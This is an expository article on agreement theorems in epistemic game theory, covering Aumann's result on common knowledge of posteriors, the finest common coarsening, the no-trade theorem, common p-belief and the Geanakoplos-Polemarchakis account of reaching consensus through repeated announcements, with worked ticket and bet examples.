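# Agreement theorems and consensus through repeated dialogue between reasoners

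## States, information and common knowledge

Agreement theorems give conditions under which reasoners who have seen different things must still hold the same belief. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved the first one. It showed that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot hold different beliefs about an event once those beliefs are common knowledge, in the technical sense, between them. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two such people can reach agreement in finitely many rounds by telling each other their current probabilities and revising them in response to what they hear.

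People who respect each other's judgment often disagree. If their differences come only from what each has happened to see, then a colleague's opinion is evidence about what the colleague saw, and a disagreement that persists after a frank conversation needs some other explanation. Researchers study both whether dialogue ends in agreement and whether the agreed belief is a good one. These are separate questions, since Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found cases in which the agreed belief differs from the one that the two people would have reached by sharing all their information.

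Neither question has a clear answer without a precise account of what each reasoner knows, including what each knows about the other's knowledge.

### States and partitions

A state of the world is a complete description of everything relevant, including what each reasoner has observed. Exactly one state is true, and the reasoners (economists call them agents) generally do not know which. An event is a set of states, and it happens if the true state is in the set.

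A small example from the economist Annie Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates every definition. It has nine states, numbered 1 to 9, which one can picture as tickets in a hat. A referee draws one ticket and looks at it. The event of interest is {3,4}, that the ticket is a 3 or a 4. The referee tells agent 1 whether the number is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}, and tells agent 2 whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. The ticket is number 1, so agent 1 learns that the number is from 1 to 3, and agent 2 learns that it is from 1 to 4.

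Those two lists of sets are the agents' information partitions. An information partition divides the states into cells, without gaps or overlaps, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same cell. An agent knows an event when every state in his current cell belongs to it. Agent 1, whose cell is {1,2,3}, knows that the number is below 5. He does not know whether {3,4} has happened, because 3 belongs to that event but 1 and 2 do not.

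This way of modelling knowledge idealises a good deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), an agent with a partition never knows anything false, knows every consequence of what she knows, and knows what she knows. She also knows what she does not know, which is perhaps the hardest condition for a real person to meet. Someone who has never thought of a possibility fails it. Without that condition, the sets of states an agent considers possible need not form a partition.

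The agents also know each other's partitions. Agent 1 knows the list of agent 2's cells, though he may not know which cell agent 2 is in. Aumann argued that assuming this does not limit the model, because a full description of a state already includes how information reaches each person. Liang gives an example in which agent 1 has seen which of two states is true and wonders whether agent 2 has seen it as well. Splitting each state in two, according to whether agent 2 looked, turns agent 1's doubt about agent 2's partition into an ordinary doubt about the state. However, the agents then need shared starting probabilities for who has looked at what, as well as for the facts themselves.

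### Priors and posteriors

Those starting probabilities are the common prior, the one probability distribution over states that all the agents held before receiving private information. In the ticket example, it gives each state probability 1/9. The game theorist John Harsanyi defended the assumption of a common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that this argument only restates the assumption.

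An agent's posterior is her probability after conditioning on what she has observed. Write P for the prior, A for the event and C for the agent's cell. Then

P(A given C) = P(A and C) / P(C),

which makes sense as long as every cell has positive prior probability. Of the three states in agent 1's cell, one lies in the event, so his posterior is (1/9)/(3/9) = 1/3. Of the four states in agent 2's cell, two do, and her posterior is (2/9)/(4/9) = 1/2. Neither has made a mistake. The same calculation for the other states gives the full picture.

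| True state | Agent 1's cell | Agent 1's posterior | Agent 2's cell | Agent 2's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| 4 | {4,5,6} | 1/3 | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| 5 or 6 | {4,5,6} | 1/3 | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| 7 or 8 | {7,8,9} | 0 | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| 9 | {7,8,9} | 0 | {9} | 0 |

### Knowing the other's number

Before either agent speaks, each can work out the other's posterior. Agent 1 knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3. In all of those states agent 2 has heard "1 to 4" and believes 1/2, so he knows her posterior. Agent 2 knows that the number is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If it is 1, 2 or 3, agent 1 believes 1/3. If it is 4, he has heard "4 to 6", and he again believes 1/3 because one of the three states in that cell is in the event. So she knows his posterior too, and both agents know that their posteriors differ.

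Aumann's theorem allows this disagreement because the posteriors are not common knowledge. Agent 1 knows agent 2's posterior, but she does not know that he knows it, because she cannot rule out state 4. In that state, agent 1 would know only that the state is in {4,5,6}, so he would be unsure whether her posterior is 1/2 (if the state is 4) or 0 (if it is 5 or 6). Knowledge of agent 1's posterior extends one level further. Agent 2 knows his posterior and agent 1 knows that she knows it, but she does not know that he knows this, again because she cannot rule out state 4.

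An event is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Leifer and Duarte, 2022) defines an event as mutual knowledge of the second degree when everyone knows that it is mutual knowledge, of the third degree when everyone knows that, and so on. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every degree, which *Common Knowledge* (Geanakoplos, 1992) describes as the limit of a potentially infinite chain of reasoning about knowledge. In the ticket example, the pair of posteriors (1/3, 1/2) occurs in states 1 to 4 but is mutual knowledge only in states 1 to 3. No cell of agent 2's partition fits inside {1,2,3}, so agent 2 never knows that the pair is mutual knowledge, and the pair is not mutual knowledge of the second degree in any state.

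The higher levels of knowledge can affect what people do, as a puzzle retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which both already know, and then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second. Each has reasoned that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. They could not have reasoned this way before the announcement, because neither knew that the other knew that anyone was messy. The announcement turned a fact that everyone knew into common knowledge, so each diner could then learn something from the other's failure to move. With ten messy diners, the same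 argument takes ten rings.

### The finest common coarsening

Nobody can check an infinite list of statements one at a time. The philosopher David Lewis, who analysed common knowledge in 1969, worried about how finite minds could have it. Aumann's paper gives a finite test for common knowledge, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Morris Friedell with an earlier one.

The test for common knowledge uses only the two agents' partitions. A partition is a coarsening of another if it can be made by merging whole cells of the other. A common coarsening is a coarsening of both agents' partitions. There may be many, and the finest common coarsening (the "meet" in Aumann's terms) is the one with the smallest cells. An event is common knowledge in a given state if it includes the whole cell of the finest common coarsening that contains that state.

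To find that cell, Liang draws one agent's partition above the other's, with the states lined up, and imagines an ant on the true state. The ant can walk anywhere within a cell, and at any state it can cross to the same state in the other partition. The states it can reach make up the cell. In the ticket example, the ant starts at 1 and can reach 2 and 3 in agent 1's partition. Agent 2's cell {1,2,3,4} lets it reach 4. It then crosses back to agent 1's partition to reach 5 and 6, to agent 2's to reach 7 and 8, and to agent 1's again to reach 9. Since the ant can reach every state, the finest common coarsening has a single cell containing all nine, and the agents have common knowledge only that the ticket's number is from 1 to 9. Both agents know that the number is not 9, but even this is not common knowledge.

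The ant's hops correspond to links in the chain of knowing. Agent 1 considers 1, 2 and 3 possible. For all he knows, agent 2 also considers 4 possible and thinks that he may consider 5 and 6 possible. The statement "agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows that E" is true exactly when E includes every state the ant can reach with one hop, starting in agent 1's partition. Each further "knows that" allows one more hop. An event is therefore known at every level if and only if it includes every state the ant can reach. If there are finitely many states, the search ends, so the infinite chain can be checked in finitely many steps.

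A slight change to the example creates a common-knowledge cell. Suppose agent 2's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6,7,8} and {9}. Now {1,2,3} is a cell for both agents, so no chain of overlapping cells leads out of it. When the true state is in {1,2,3}, whatever holds throughout that cell is common knowledge, including the two posteriors, which are both 1/3.

Aumann says that two people come to have common knowledge of something specific by telling each other and trusting each other. Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game, as Liang presents it, shows that private confirmations, however many, cannot replace open communication. Agent 1 learns whether conditions are *a* or *b*. If they are *b*, his computer emails agent 2's computer, which automatically sends a confirmation, which his computer then confirms, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and each agent sees only how many messages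 his or her own computer has sent. An agent whose computer has stopped cannot tell whether its last message or the reply was lost. Each cell of states that an agent cannot tell apart therefore overlaps with the next, and this chain of cells leads back to the state in which conditions are *a* and no message was sent. As a result, *b* is not common knowledge after any finite number of emails.

Rubinstein then gives the agents a choice between a safe action and a risky one that benefits them both only if conditions are *b* and both choose it. Agent 1 should play safe under *a*, and if he does, the only equilibrium is for both agents always to play safe, even after a thousand confirmations. This result concerns action under a threat of loss, and beliefs need not be so fragile. But it shows that many levels of mutual knowledge can fall well short of common knowledge.

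### What the agents know between them

The subject's second question is whether the agreed belief is a good one. The usual standard of comparison is the pooled-information posterior, the probability that the agents would hold if each knew everything that any of them had observed. It is calculated using the common refinement of their partitions (Aumann's "join"), whose cells are the non-empty overlaps between agent 1's cells and agent 2's. In the ticket example these are {1,2,3}, {4}, {5,6}, {7,8} and {9}, the rows of the table above. The pooled-information posterior is the prior conditioned on whichever of these cells contains the true state.

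When the referee holds ticket 1, the overlap is {1,2,3} and the pooled-information posterior is 1/3. Agent 1 already holds that belief, and nothing agent 2 has seen could change it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, call such an agent an expert on the event. The pooled posterior is the best estimate the agents' joint evidence supports, but it can differ from the truth. If the ticket were a 3, the event would have happened, yet the agents would still give it a probability of only 1/3 after combining all their evidence.

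Suppose instead that the ticket is a 4. Agent 1 believes 1/3 and agent 2 believes 1/2, as before, but the overlap of {4,5,6} and {1,2,3,4} is the single state 4, so the pooled-information posterior is 1. In state 1, the same two opinions went with a pooled posterior of 1/3. Their average, 5/12, is wrong in both states, and any rule that always gives the same answer for the same two opinions is wrong in at least one of them. Telling state 1 from state 4 therefore requires more than the agents' initial opinions, such as how each agent responds on hearing the other's.

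## Aumann's theorem of 1976 and its proof

Aumann published his theorem "with some diffidence", because he thought it mathematically trivial once the right framework was in place.

The theorem assumes that two agents have the same prior P and that any overlap between a cell of one agent's partition and a cell of the other's has positive probability. If it is common knowledge in the true state that agent 1's posterior for an event A is q1 and agent 2's is q2, then q1 = q2, even if the agents have observed very different things.

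### The proof

Let M be the cell of the finest common coarsening that contains the true state. Anything that is common knowledge holds throughout M, so M is the smallest commonly known event.

M consists of whole cells of agent 1's partition, which do not overlap. Call them C1, C2 and so on. Since it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior is q1, his posterior is q1 in every one of these cells. By the definition of a posterior, each cell C therefore satisfies

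P(A and C) = q1 × P(C).

Adding up these equations over all of agent 1's cells in M gives

P(A and M) = q1 × P(M),

so q1 = P(A given M). But M also consists of whole cells of agent 2's partition, and the same steps give q2 = P(A given M). The two posteriors equal the same number, so they equal each other.

The proof uses the fact that an agent's posteriors across M, weighted by the probability of each cell, always average to P(A given M), whether or not anyone knows them. In the ticket example, M contains all nine states. Agent 1's posterior is 1/3 in six of them and 0 in three, which averages to 2/9. Agent 2's is 1/2 in four and 0 in five, which also averages to 2/9. If the posteriors are common knowledge, each agent's posterior is the same everywhere in M, so both must equal P(A given M).

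Leifer and Duarte give the proof for any finite number of agents, not only two, and all the agents' posteriors must equal P(A given M). Liang also proves a version for expectations that allows infinitely many states. For instance, if two agents' estimates of next year's rainfall are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal.

### What each assumption contributes

Common knowledge makes the posteriors constant across M. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states in which the agents disagree even though one posterior is common knowledge. Agent 1's cells are {1,2} and {3,4}, agent 2's are {1,2,3} and {4}, and the event is {1,4}. In state 1, agent 1 believes 1/2 and agent 2 believes 1/3, and each knows the other's posterior. Agent 1's posterior is common knowledge because it is 1/2 in both of his cells, but agent 2's is not, because it would be 1 in state 4. Her posteriors average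 to (3/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(1) = 1/2, as the proof requires, but her posterior in state 1 is below that average.

The common prior ensures that both agents' averages are equal. If the agents had different priors, P1 and P2, the proof would show only that q1 = P1(A given M) and q2 = P2(A given M), and these can be as far apart as the priors allow. Whether real people have a common prior is disputed, and is discussed later.

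Conditioning connects each posterior to the prior. Suppose a project's prior probability of success is 1/2. Agent 1 receives no information. Agent 2 reads a report that may be encouraging or discouraging, but she is so attached to the project that she raises her probability to 0.6 either way. Both posteriors can then be common knowledge even though they differ. A Bayesian could not respond this way, because her possible posteriors must average to her prior. As Liang puts it informally, someone who expects to change her mind in a particular direction should have done so already.

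Aumann's theorem also depends on less visible assumptions. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's model makes it common knowledge which prior the agents share, that they both update by conditioning, that they learn only truths, and that they know what they know. Lederman shows that natural ways of weakening any one of these assumptions allow commonly known disagreement.

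One of his examples has six states, numbered 1 to 6. An agent called Evens learns whether the state is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}, and an agent called Odds learns whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. Evens always has a uniform prior. Odds has a uniform prior in states 1 to 3, but in states 4 to 6 his prior gives state 5 probability 4/9 and every other state 1/9. Each state therefore specifies Odds's prior as well as the number. In every state, Evens assigns probability 1/2 to the number being even, and Odds assigns it 1/3, since (1/9 + 1/9)/(6/9) is also 1/3. Both posteriors are therefore common knowledge. If the true state is 1, the agents have the same prior and still disagree. Their having the same prior is not common knowledge, because Odds cannot rule out state 3, in which Evens could not rule out state 4, where their priors differ.

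Aumann's model idealises agents as always knowing when they do not know something. Lederman notes that the theorem still holds in finite models without this idealisation.

### What does not follow from the theorem

The theorem assumes common knowledge and does not describe how people reach it, so it does not imply that two people who talk will agree. Aumann illustrates the difficulty with a coin of unknown bias, for which both agents start with a uniform prior. Each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

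Now suppose that each agent makes several tosses and does not know how many the other made. Three heads in four tosses also lead to a probability of 2/3, and one head in four leads to 1/3. The agents may announce the same two numbers as before, but neither can tell how many tosses the other's number is based on, and Aumann doubts that they would agree after one exchange. He claims that they would agree if they kept announcing their revised posteriors. Later authors examined this claim in detail.

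Agents can agree without having shared their evidence. The announcements 2/3 and 1/3 could come from one toss each, in which case the combined evidence supports 1/2. They could also come from one head in one toss and one head in four, which together make two heads in five tosses and support 3/7.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agents are right. They agree on P(A given M), the same probability an outsider would reach knowing only what is common knowledge between them. Each agent usually knows more than M, but this extra private information does not affect the probability they agree on, even if their combined observations would settle whether A is true.

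### Agreement about decisions

People often announce a choice rather than a probability, as when two doctors each say whether they would operate. Jonathan Cave (1983) and Michael Bacharach (1985) independently extended Aumann's theorem to decisions of any kind. They gave each agent a decision function, a rule that assigns a choice to every possible body of information, and assumed that the agents were like-minded, meaning they all used the same rule.

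They also assumed a version of the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an agent who would make the same choice on learning any one of several mutually exclusive facts also makes that choice when she knows only that one of them is true. For example, a doctor who would operate on a type X tumour and on a type Y tumour should also operate when she knows only that the tumour is one of the two.

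The proof follows Aumann's. Suppose it is common knowledge that doctor 1 would operate and doctor 2 would wait. Doctor 1 operates in each of his cells within M, so by the sure-thing principle the rule prescribes operating for someone who knows only M. Doctor 2 waits in each of her cells within M, so the rule also prescribes waiting for that person, which is a contradiction. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the decision is which probability to state. Conditional probabilities always satisfy the principle, since an event that has probability q given each of several exclusive facts has probability q given that one of them is true.

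*Counterfactuals in "agreeing to disagree" type results* recounts Moses and Nachum's 1990 objection that a standard partition model cannot meaningfully express these two assumptions. The proof relies on what a doctor would do if she knew only M. But both doctors have examined the patient, and the model may contain no state in which either of them knows only M. The paper repairs the argument by adding counterfactual states and specifying what the agents would believe in them.

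Samet (2010) instead compares agents with each other. He assumes, as Pacuit and Yang (2025) describe it in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, that an agent who knows that a colleague is at least as knowledgeable as she is, and who knows the colleague's decision, makes the same decision. Samet also calls an agent an "epistemic dummy" if everyone else is always at least as knowledgeable as she is. Suppose that a trainee who knows only M joins the two doctors. She knows that doctor 1 is at least as knowledgeable as she is and would operate, so she would operate. She also knows that doctor 2 is at least as knowledgeable as she is and would wait, so she would wait. This contradiction rules out the commonly known disagreement, and the argument needs no assumption about what the doctors would do if they knew less. Its strength depends on whether one should always defer to a better-informed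 colleague, which is more plausible when the colleagues have the same aims. *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree* (Samet 2022) shows that this rule of following the knowledgeable is equivalent to a condition on bodies of knowledge that Samet calls independence of irrelevant knowledge.

### Why private information gives no reason to trade

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) showed in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that, under certain conditions, a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop cannot profit by trading on it, because anyone willing to take the other side of the trade has information too.

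Milgrom and Stokey's theorem assumes that the traders are risk-averse or risk-neutral, and that before any reports arrive they have already made every trade that could benefit one of them without harming another. The traders can have different priors about how likely a good harvest is, so long as they agree on how likely each report would be given a good harvest or a bad one. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs concordant. Private reports then arrive and the traders' posteriors diverge. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone finds it at least as good as not trading, then everyone is indifferent between the trade and not trading. If the traders are all strictly risk-averse, no actual trade can meet these conditions.

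The proof again uses averages over M. Suppose everyone weakly prefers the trade and one trader strictly prefers it. Since these preferences are common knowledge, the others find the trade acceptable in all of their cells within M. Before the reports arrived, the traders could therefore have agreed to make the trade if the true state was in M and to do nothing otherwise. Averaged over the cells, this plan would have harmed nobody and benefited one trader. The plan depends on the reports as well as on the harvest, but traders with concordant beliefs who do not seek risk would do at least as well with a version averaged over the reports. So a beneficial trade was still available at the start, which contradicts the assumption that there was none.

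Milgrom and Stokey work through a small bet to show how much depends on common knowledge. Agent 1 wins a dollar from agent 2 if the outcome is "up" (to give their two outcomes names) and pays her a dollar if it is "down". There are five possible signals, with these prior probabilities:

| Signal | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
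| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Agent 1 can tell only whether the signal is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5}, and agent 2 can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2,3} or {4,5}. The signal is 3. Agent 1 assigns "up" a probability of 0.20/0.30 = 2/3, and agent 2 assigns "down" the same probability. If they consider only their own evidence, both accept.

They also accept if they reason one step further. Agent 1 knows that the signal is 3 or 4, and agent 2 would accept on her own evidence in either case, so agent 1 learns nothing new from her acceptance. Agent 2 likewise learns nothing new from his.

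Agent 2 would refuse the bet at signal 1, where "up" is four times as likely as "down". If agent 1 sees {1,2} and she accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for him, so he should refuse whenever he sees {1,2}. He should also refuse at 5. By similar reasoning, agent 2 should refuse when she sees {4,5}. The bet can then take effect only at signal 3, where the two outcomes are equally likely, so agents who reason this through and are even slightly risk-averse turn it down.

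Under its assumptions, the no-trade theorem rules out trade motivated only by private information. Other trade is still possible. For example, a farmer who wants to insure her harvest has a reason to trade even if she knows no more than the buyer, as long as earlier trading has not already met that need. This conclusion differs from Aumann's because the traders' beliefs about the harvest may still differ when they decline to bet on it.

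### Bets as a test for a common prior

If agents have a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge that a bet is favourable to all of them. A bet is a list of payments that add up to zero in every state. Under a common prior, the agents' expected gains given M also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

The converse is also true in a finite model. If no bet could ever be commonly known to favour everyone, a single prior could have produced all the agents' posteriors. Dov Samet (1998) and Yossi Feinberg (2000) studied this characterisation. For two agents, the proof is geometric. The priors that could have produced agent 1's posteriors form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. The same holds for agent 2. If the two sets have no prior in common, a flat surface separates them. Its equation assigns each state a number, which can serve as a payment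 from agent 2 to agent 1. Both agents expect to profit from this bet, whatever they have observed.

Lederman's Evens and Odds show how the test works. Suppose that Odds pays Evens 7 dollars if the number is even and Evens pays Odds 5 dollars if it is not. Evens, who thinks the probability of an even number is 1/2, expects to gain (7 − 5)/2 = 1 dollar. Odds, who thinks it is 1/3, expects to gain (2/3)(5) − (1/3)(7) = 1 dollar. Both expect to gain in all six states, so no single prior could have produced their posteriors across the whole model, even though they share a prior in states 1 to 3. Lederman's example is therefore consistent with Aumann's theorem, but it shows that the theorem requires more than its usual short statement suggests.

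Looking for bets is a more sensitive test for a common prior than looking for disagreements about single events. A group may lack a common prior even if it has no commonly known disagreement about any event, but it must have one if no bet is commonly known to be favourable to every member.

### When common knowledge is only approximate

Real people rarely have common knowledge in the strict sense, but Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that an approximate version of the theorem holds if common knowledge is weakened to common p-belief. Zvika Neeman refined their result in 1996. An agent p-believes an event if she gives it a probability of at least p. The event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. As Pacuit and Yang state the result, if agents with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors for an event,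 those posteriors differ by at most 1 − p, so they are equal when p is 1.

One can prove this by adapting Aumann's averaging argument. Let E be the set of states in which the posteriors r1 and r2 are common p-belief. For each agent, let D be the set of states in which that agent gives E a probability of at least p. D consists of whole cells, the agent's posterior is the same in all of them, and D includes E. Averaging over the cells shows that each agent's posterior is the probability of A given that agent's D. The two sets can differ, but E has a probability of at least p given either one. If z is the probability of A given E, both posteriors therefore lie between pz and pz + (1 − p), an interval of length 1 − p.

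With p = 0.95, the posteriors can differ by at most 0.05. If z is 0.6, for instance, both lie between 0.57 and 0.62. The difference can reach 0.05, as in an example where the referee draws one of twenty tickets from a hat and the event is that the ticket is number 20. Agent 1 learns nothing about the draw, and agent 2 learns whether the ticket is number 20. If it is not, agent 1's posterior is 0.05 and agent 2's is 0. The posteriors have these values whenever the ticket is one of numbers 1 to 19. Agent 1 gives that a probability of 0.95, and agent 2 is certain of it. The posteriors are therefore common 0.95-belief, and they differ by exactly 0.05.

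This result is consistent with Rubinstein's email game, in which even a thousand confirmations did not substitute for common knowledge, because those confirmations do not make condition *b* common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Liang's calculation shows that an agent whose computer has stopped thinks it slightly more likely that his last message was lost than that the reply was. Any set of states that might support common p-belief in *b* includes a state with the fewest messages, and in that state one of the agents gives the set a probability below 1/2.

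Pacuit and Yang asked how much of ordinary probability this argument needs. They replaced probabilities with plausibility values, which need not be numbers or all be comparable with each other. These values can be added, and they resemble averages in that if an event's plausibility lies between two bounds given each of several mutually exclusive facts, it lies between the same bounds given only that one of them is true. Pacuit and Yang proved two versions of the approximate theorem in this setting. One also requires a form of multiplication, so that conditional plausibilities can be chained as probabilities can. The other instead requires certain plausibilities to be comparable. The results cover several existing models of belief, including lexicographic probabilities, which rank some possibilities as infinitely less likely than others without ruling them out. They report that the theorem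 typically fails or becomes trivial in models that do not meet the conditions.

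## Reaching agreement by repeated announcements, from 1982

In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved Aumann's claim that repeated announcements lead to agreement, for two agents with a common prior and information partitions with finitely many cells. The agents take turns publicly and truthfully stating their current posteriors for one event. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2021), in *Monologues, Dialogues, and Common Priors*, note that agents who only want to learn whether the event has happened have no reason to lie, since a false number would distort the replies they later rely on.

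### How a number carries information

An announcement rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different posterior. The states that remain are publicly possible, meaning that someone who knew both partitions and heard the whole conversation, but observed nothing else, could not rule them out. Each speaker's posterior is the prior conditioned on the states in her original cell that are still publicly possible.

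In the ticket example, the event is {3,4} and the referee has drawn number 1. Agent 1 knows that the number is in {1,2,3}, and agent 2 knows that it is in {1,2,3,4}. If agent 1 speaks first, the dialogue runs as follows.

| Speaker | Announcement | States ruled out | Publicly possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
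| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 4, where he would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Agent 1's second announcement repeats his first, but it tells agent 2 something new. By then he has heard her say 1/2, so he knows that the number is at most 4. If his cell had been {4,5,6}, only 4 would have remained and he would have announced 1. Because he announced 1/3 again, she can exclude 4, much as each messy diner at the picnic learned from seeing that the other did not reach for a napkin. Agent 2's last announcement differs from her previous one, but agent 1 could have predicted it, because she would say 1/3 in every state that is still publicly possible.

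With ticket 4, the dialogue would have been 1/3, 1/2, 1, 1, so agent 1's reply is what tells states 1 and 4 apart.

### Why the dialogue ends

Suppose that some announcement after the first rules out nothing, and let K be the set of publicly possible states at that point. The speaker would have announced the same number, q, everywhere in K. The previous speaker announced r, which removed every state in which she would have announced a different number. K has not changed since, so her posterior is r everywhere in K. The publicly possible parts of each agent's cells partition K, so the averaging argument from Aumann's theorem applies, and both q and r equal P(A given K). The agents therefore agree, and every later announcement repeats the same number.

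Until the agents agree, therefore, every announcement after the first must rule something out. A speaker's number is the same throughout each of her cells, so an informative announcement removes at least one of her cells entirely. The cell containing the true state is never removed. If agent 1 has m cells and agent 2 has n, they can make at most (m − 1) + (n − 1) informative announcements before they agree. In the ticket example, this limit is four, and the agents make three. *Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis, 2016) gives a short proof of the same kind, showing that the number of rounds, with one announcement by each agent per round, is at most the number of agent 1's cells. Later work found limits for approximate agreement that do not depend on the number of cells.

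With infinitely many states, a dialogue may never end. Di Tillio and colleagues credit Lars Tyge Nielsen (1984) with proving that even then the two agents' numbers converge to the same limit with probability 1.

The agreed number can depend on who speaks first. In an example from Polemarchakis, agent 1 learns the row of a grid and agent 2 learns the column. All six squares are equally likely, and each entry gives the probability of the event in that square. (Polemarchakis allows any value other than 0 and 1 in the last square.)

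| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The true square is at the top left. If agent 1 starts, he says 1/3. He would have said 1/2 in row 2, so agent 2 now knows both the row and the column, and they agree on 1. If agent 2 starts, she says 1/2, which excludes only column 3. Agent 1's probability is then 1/2 in either row, so he also says 1/2 and the dialogue ends.

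Agents who talk in order to learn might therefore disagree about who should start. *Communication, consensus and order. Who wants to speak first?* shows that if a group has common knowledge that some members disagree about which of two speaking orders to use, both orders lead to the same consensus.

### Long dialogues without visible movement

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that for any number n, two agents can repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. The ticket example does this for n = 3 if the event is {1,5,9} instead of {3,4} and the partitions and true state stay the same.

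| Speaker | Announcement | States ruled out | Publicly possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | none | 1 to 9 |
| Agent 2 | 1/4 | 9, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 7 and 8, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Agent 2 | 1/4 | 5 and 6, where she would have said 1/2 | 1 to 4 |
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 4, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

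The pattern extends to larger numbers. With a hundred tickets, agent 1 learns which block of ten the number is in. Agent 2 learns which block of eleven it is in (1 to 11, 12 to 22, and so on up to 99), with 100 in a cell of its own. The event consists of the first number in each of agent 2's cells (1, 12, 23 and so on up to 100). If the referee draws number 1, agent 1 says 1/10 and agent 2 says 1/11 for nine rounds. In the tenth round, agent 1 still says 1/10 and agent 2 agrees. They make 18 informative announcements, the most that two partitions of ten cells each allow.

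Every announcement between the first and the last moved these agents closer to agreement, though a listener who did not know the partitions would probably take them for two stubborn people, one of whom suddenly gave in. Sergiu Hart and Yair Tauman (2004) found a similar effect in a model where traders watch the market instead of talking. As Di Tillio and colleagues describe it, market behaviour can stay constant for several periods and then crash.

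These long dialogues depend on exact ties, where different cells produce the same posterior. Agent 1's first announcement in the table reveals nothing because all three of his cells give exactly 1/3. Slightly unequal ticket probabilities would usually break the tie, and his first number would then identify his cell. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare and that, with probability 1, the agents settle in one step.

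### What a transcript reveals

Someone who sees only the stated probabilities, not the partitions, can conclude very little from them. Polemarchakis showed that any finite exchange of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 could have come from two Bayesians with a common prior, if it ends with both stating the same number. In 2023 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved a similar result that also covers exchanges that break off in disagreement. It excludes only exchanges in which one agent states 0 or 1 and the next statement differs. They compare stating a probability of 0 or 1 to claiming a proof, which a rational listener must accept if they trust the speaker's rationality.

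Their proof builds a model backwards from the end of the transcript. One possible transcript is 9/10, 1/5, 1/5, with agent 1 speaking first. The model for the ending is a ticket drawn from a hat of five, one of which is in the event. Neither agent has any further information, so both believe 1/5. The opening 9/10 requires adding 44 tickets that are in the event and one that is not, so that the event contains 45 of the 50 tickets. Agent 2 now learns which of the three groups the drawn ticket belongs to, while agent 1 learns nothing and so opens with 9/10. If the ticket is one of the original five, agent 2 answers 1/5. Agent 1 can then exclude all the added tickets, because agent 2 would have announced 1 or 0 for any of them, and agent 1 also announces 1/5.

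The same trick with the roles reversed adds an earlier announcement by agent 2. One adds tickets to each of her cells until she would open with the desired number whatever she had seen, and lets agent 1 recognise the new tickets. Repeating this step produces a transcript of any length.

The construction also covers conversations in which one agent never changes his number because he is an expert on the event. The other agent's numbers can change in any way before they reach the expert's. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis compare this to Plato's dialogues, in which a partner of Socrates such as Protagoras may first move away from the right answer.

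This result relies on complete freedom to invent the states and their probabilities. A reader who knows roughly what each speaker has observed can rule out many of these models, and may well conclude that a strange conversation was not rational.

Infinite dialogues are more constrained. Di Tillio and colleagues study agents who announce their posteriors simultaneously in every round, and they require that everything an agent learns over the whole dialogue has positive joint probability. Large revisions reduce this probability. To raise a belief from 0.4 to 0.5, for instance, an agent must receive news that had a probability of at most 0.8, because 0.5 times the probability of the news cannot exceed 0.4. An endless series of revisions of that size would have probability zero, so the sizes of each agent's revisions must add up to a finite total.

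Suppose a single learner could produce each of two sequences of numbers, and both sequences stay at least a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that the two can form a dialogue under a common prior if and only if the gaps between them also add up to a finite total. In one of their examples, agent 1's numbers fall and agent 2's rise towards the same limit, about 0.31. From the second round on, the gaps are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. Their sum grows without bound, so these agents cannot have a common prior even though they converge. Gaps that halved every round would meet the condition.

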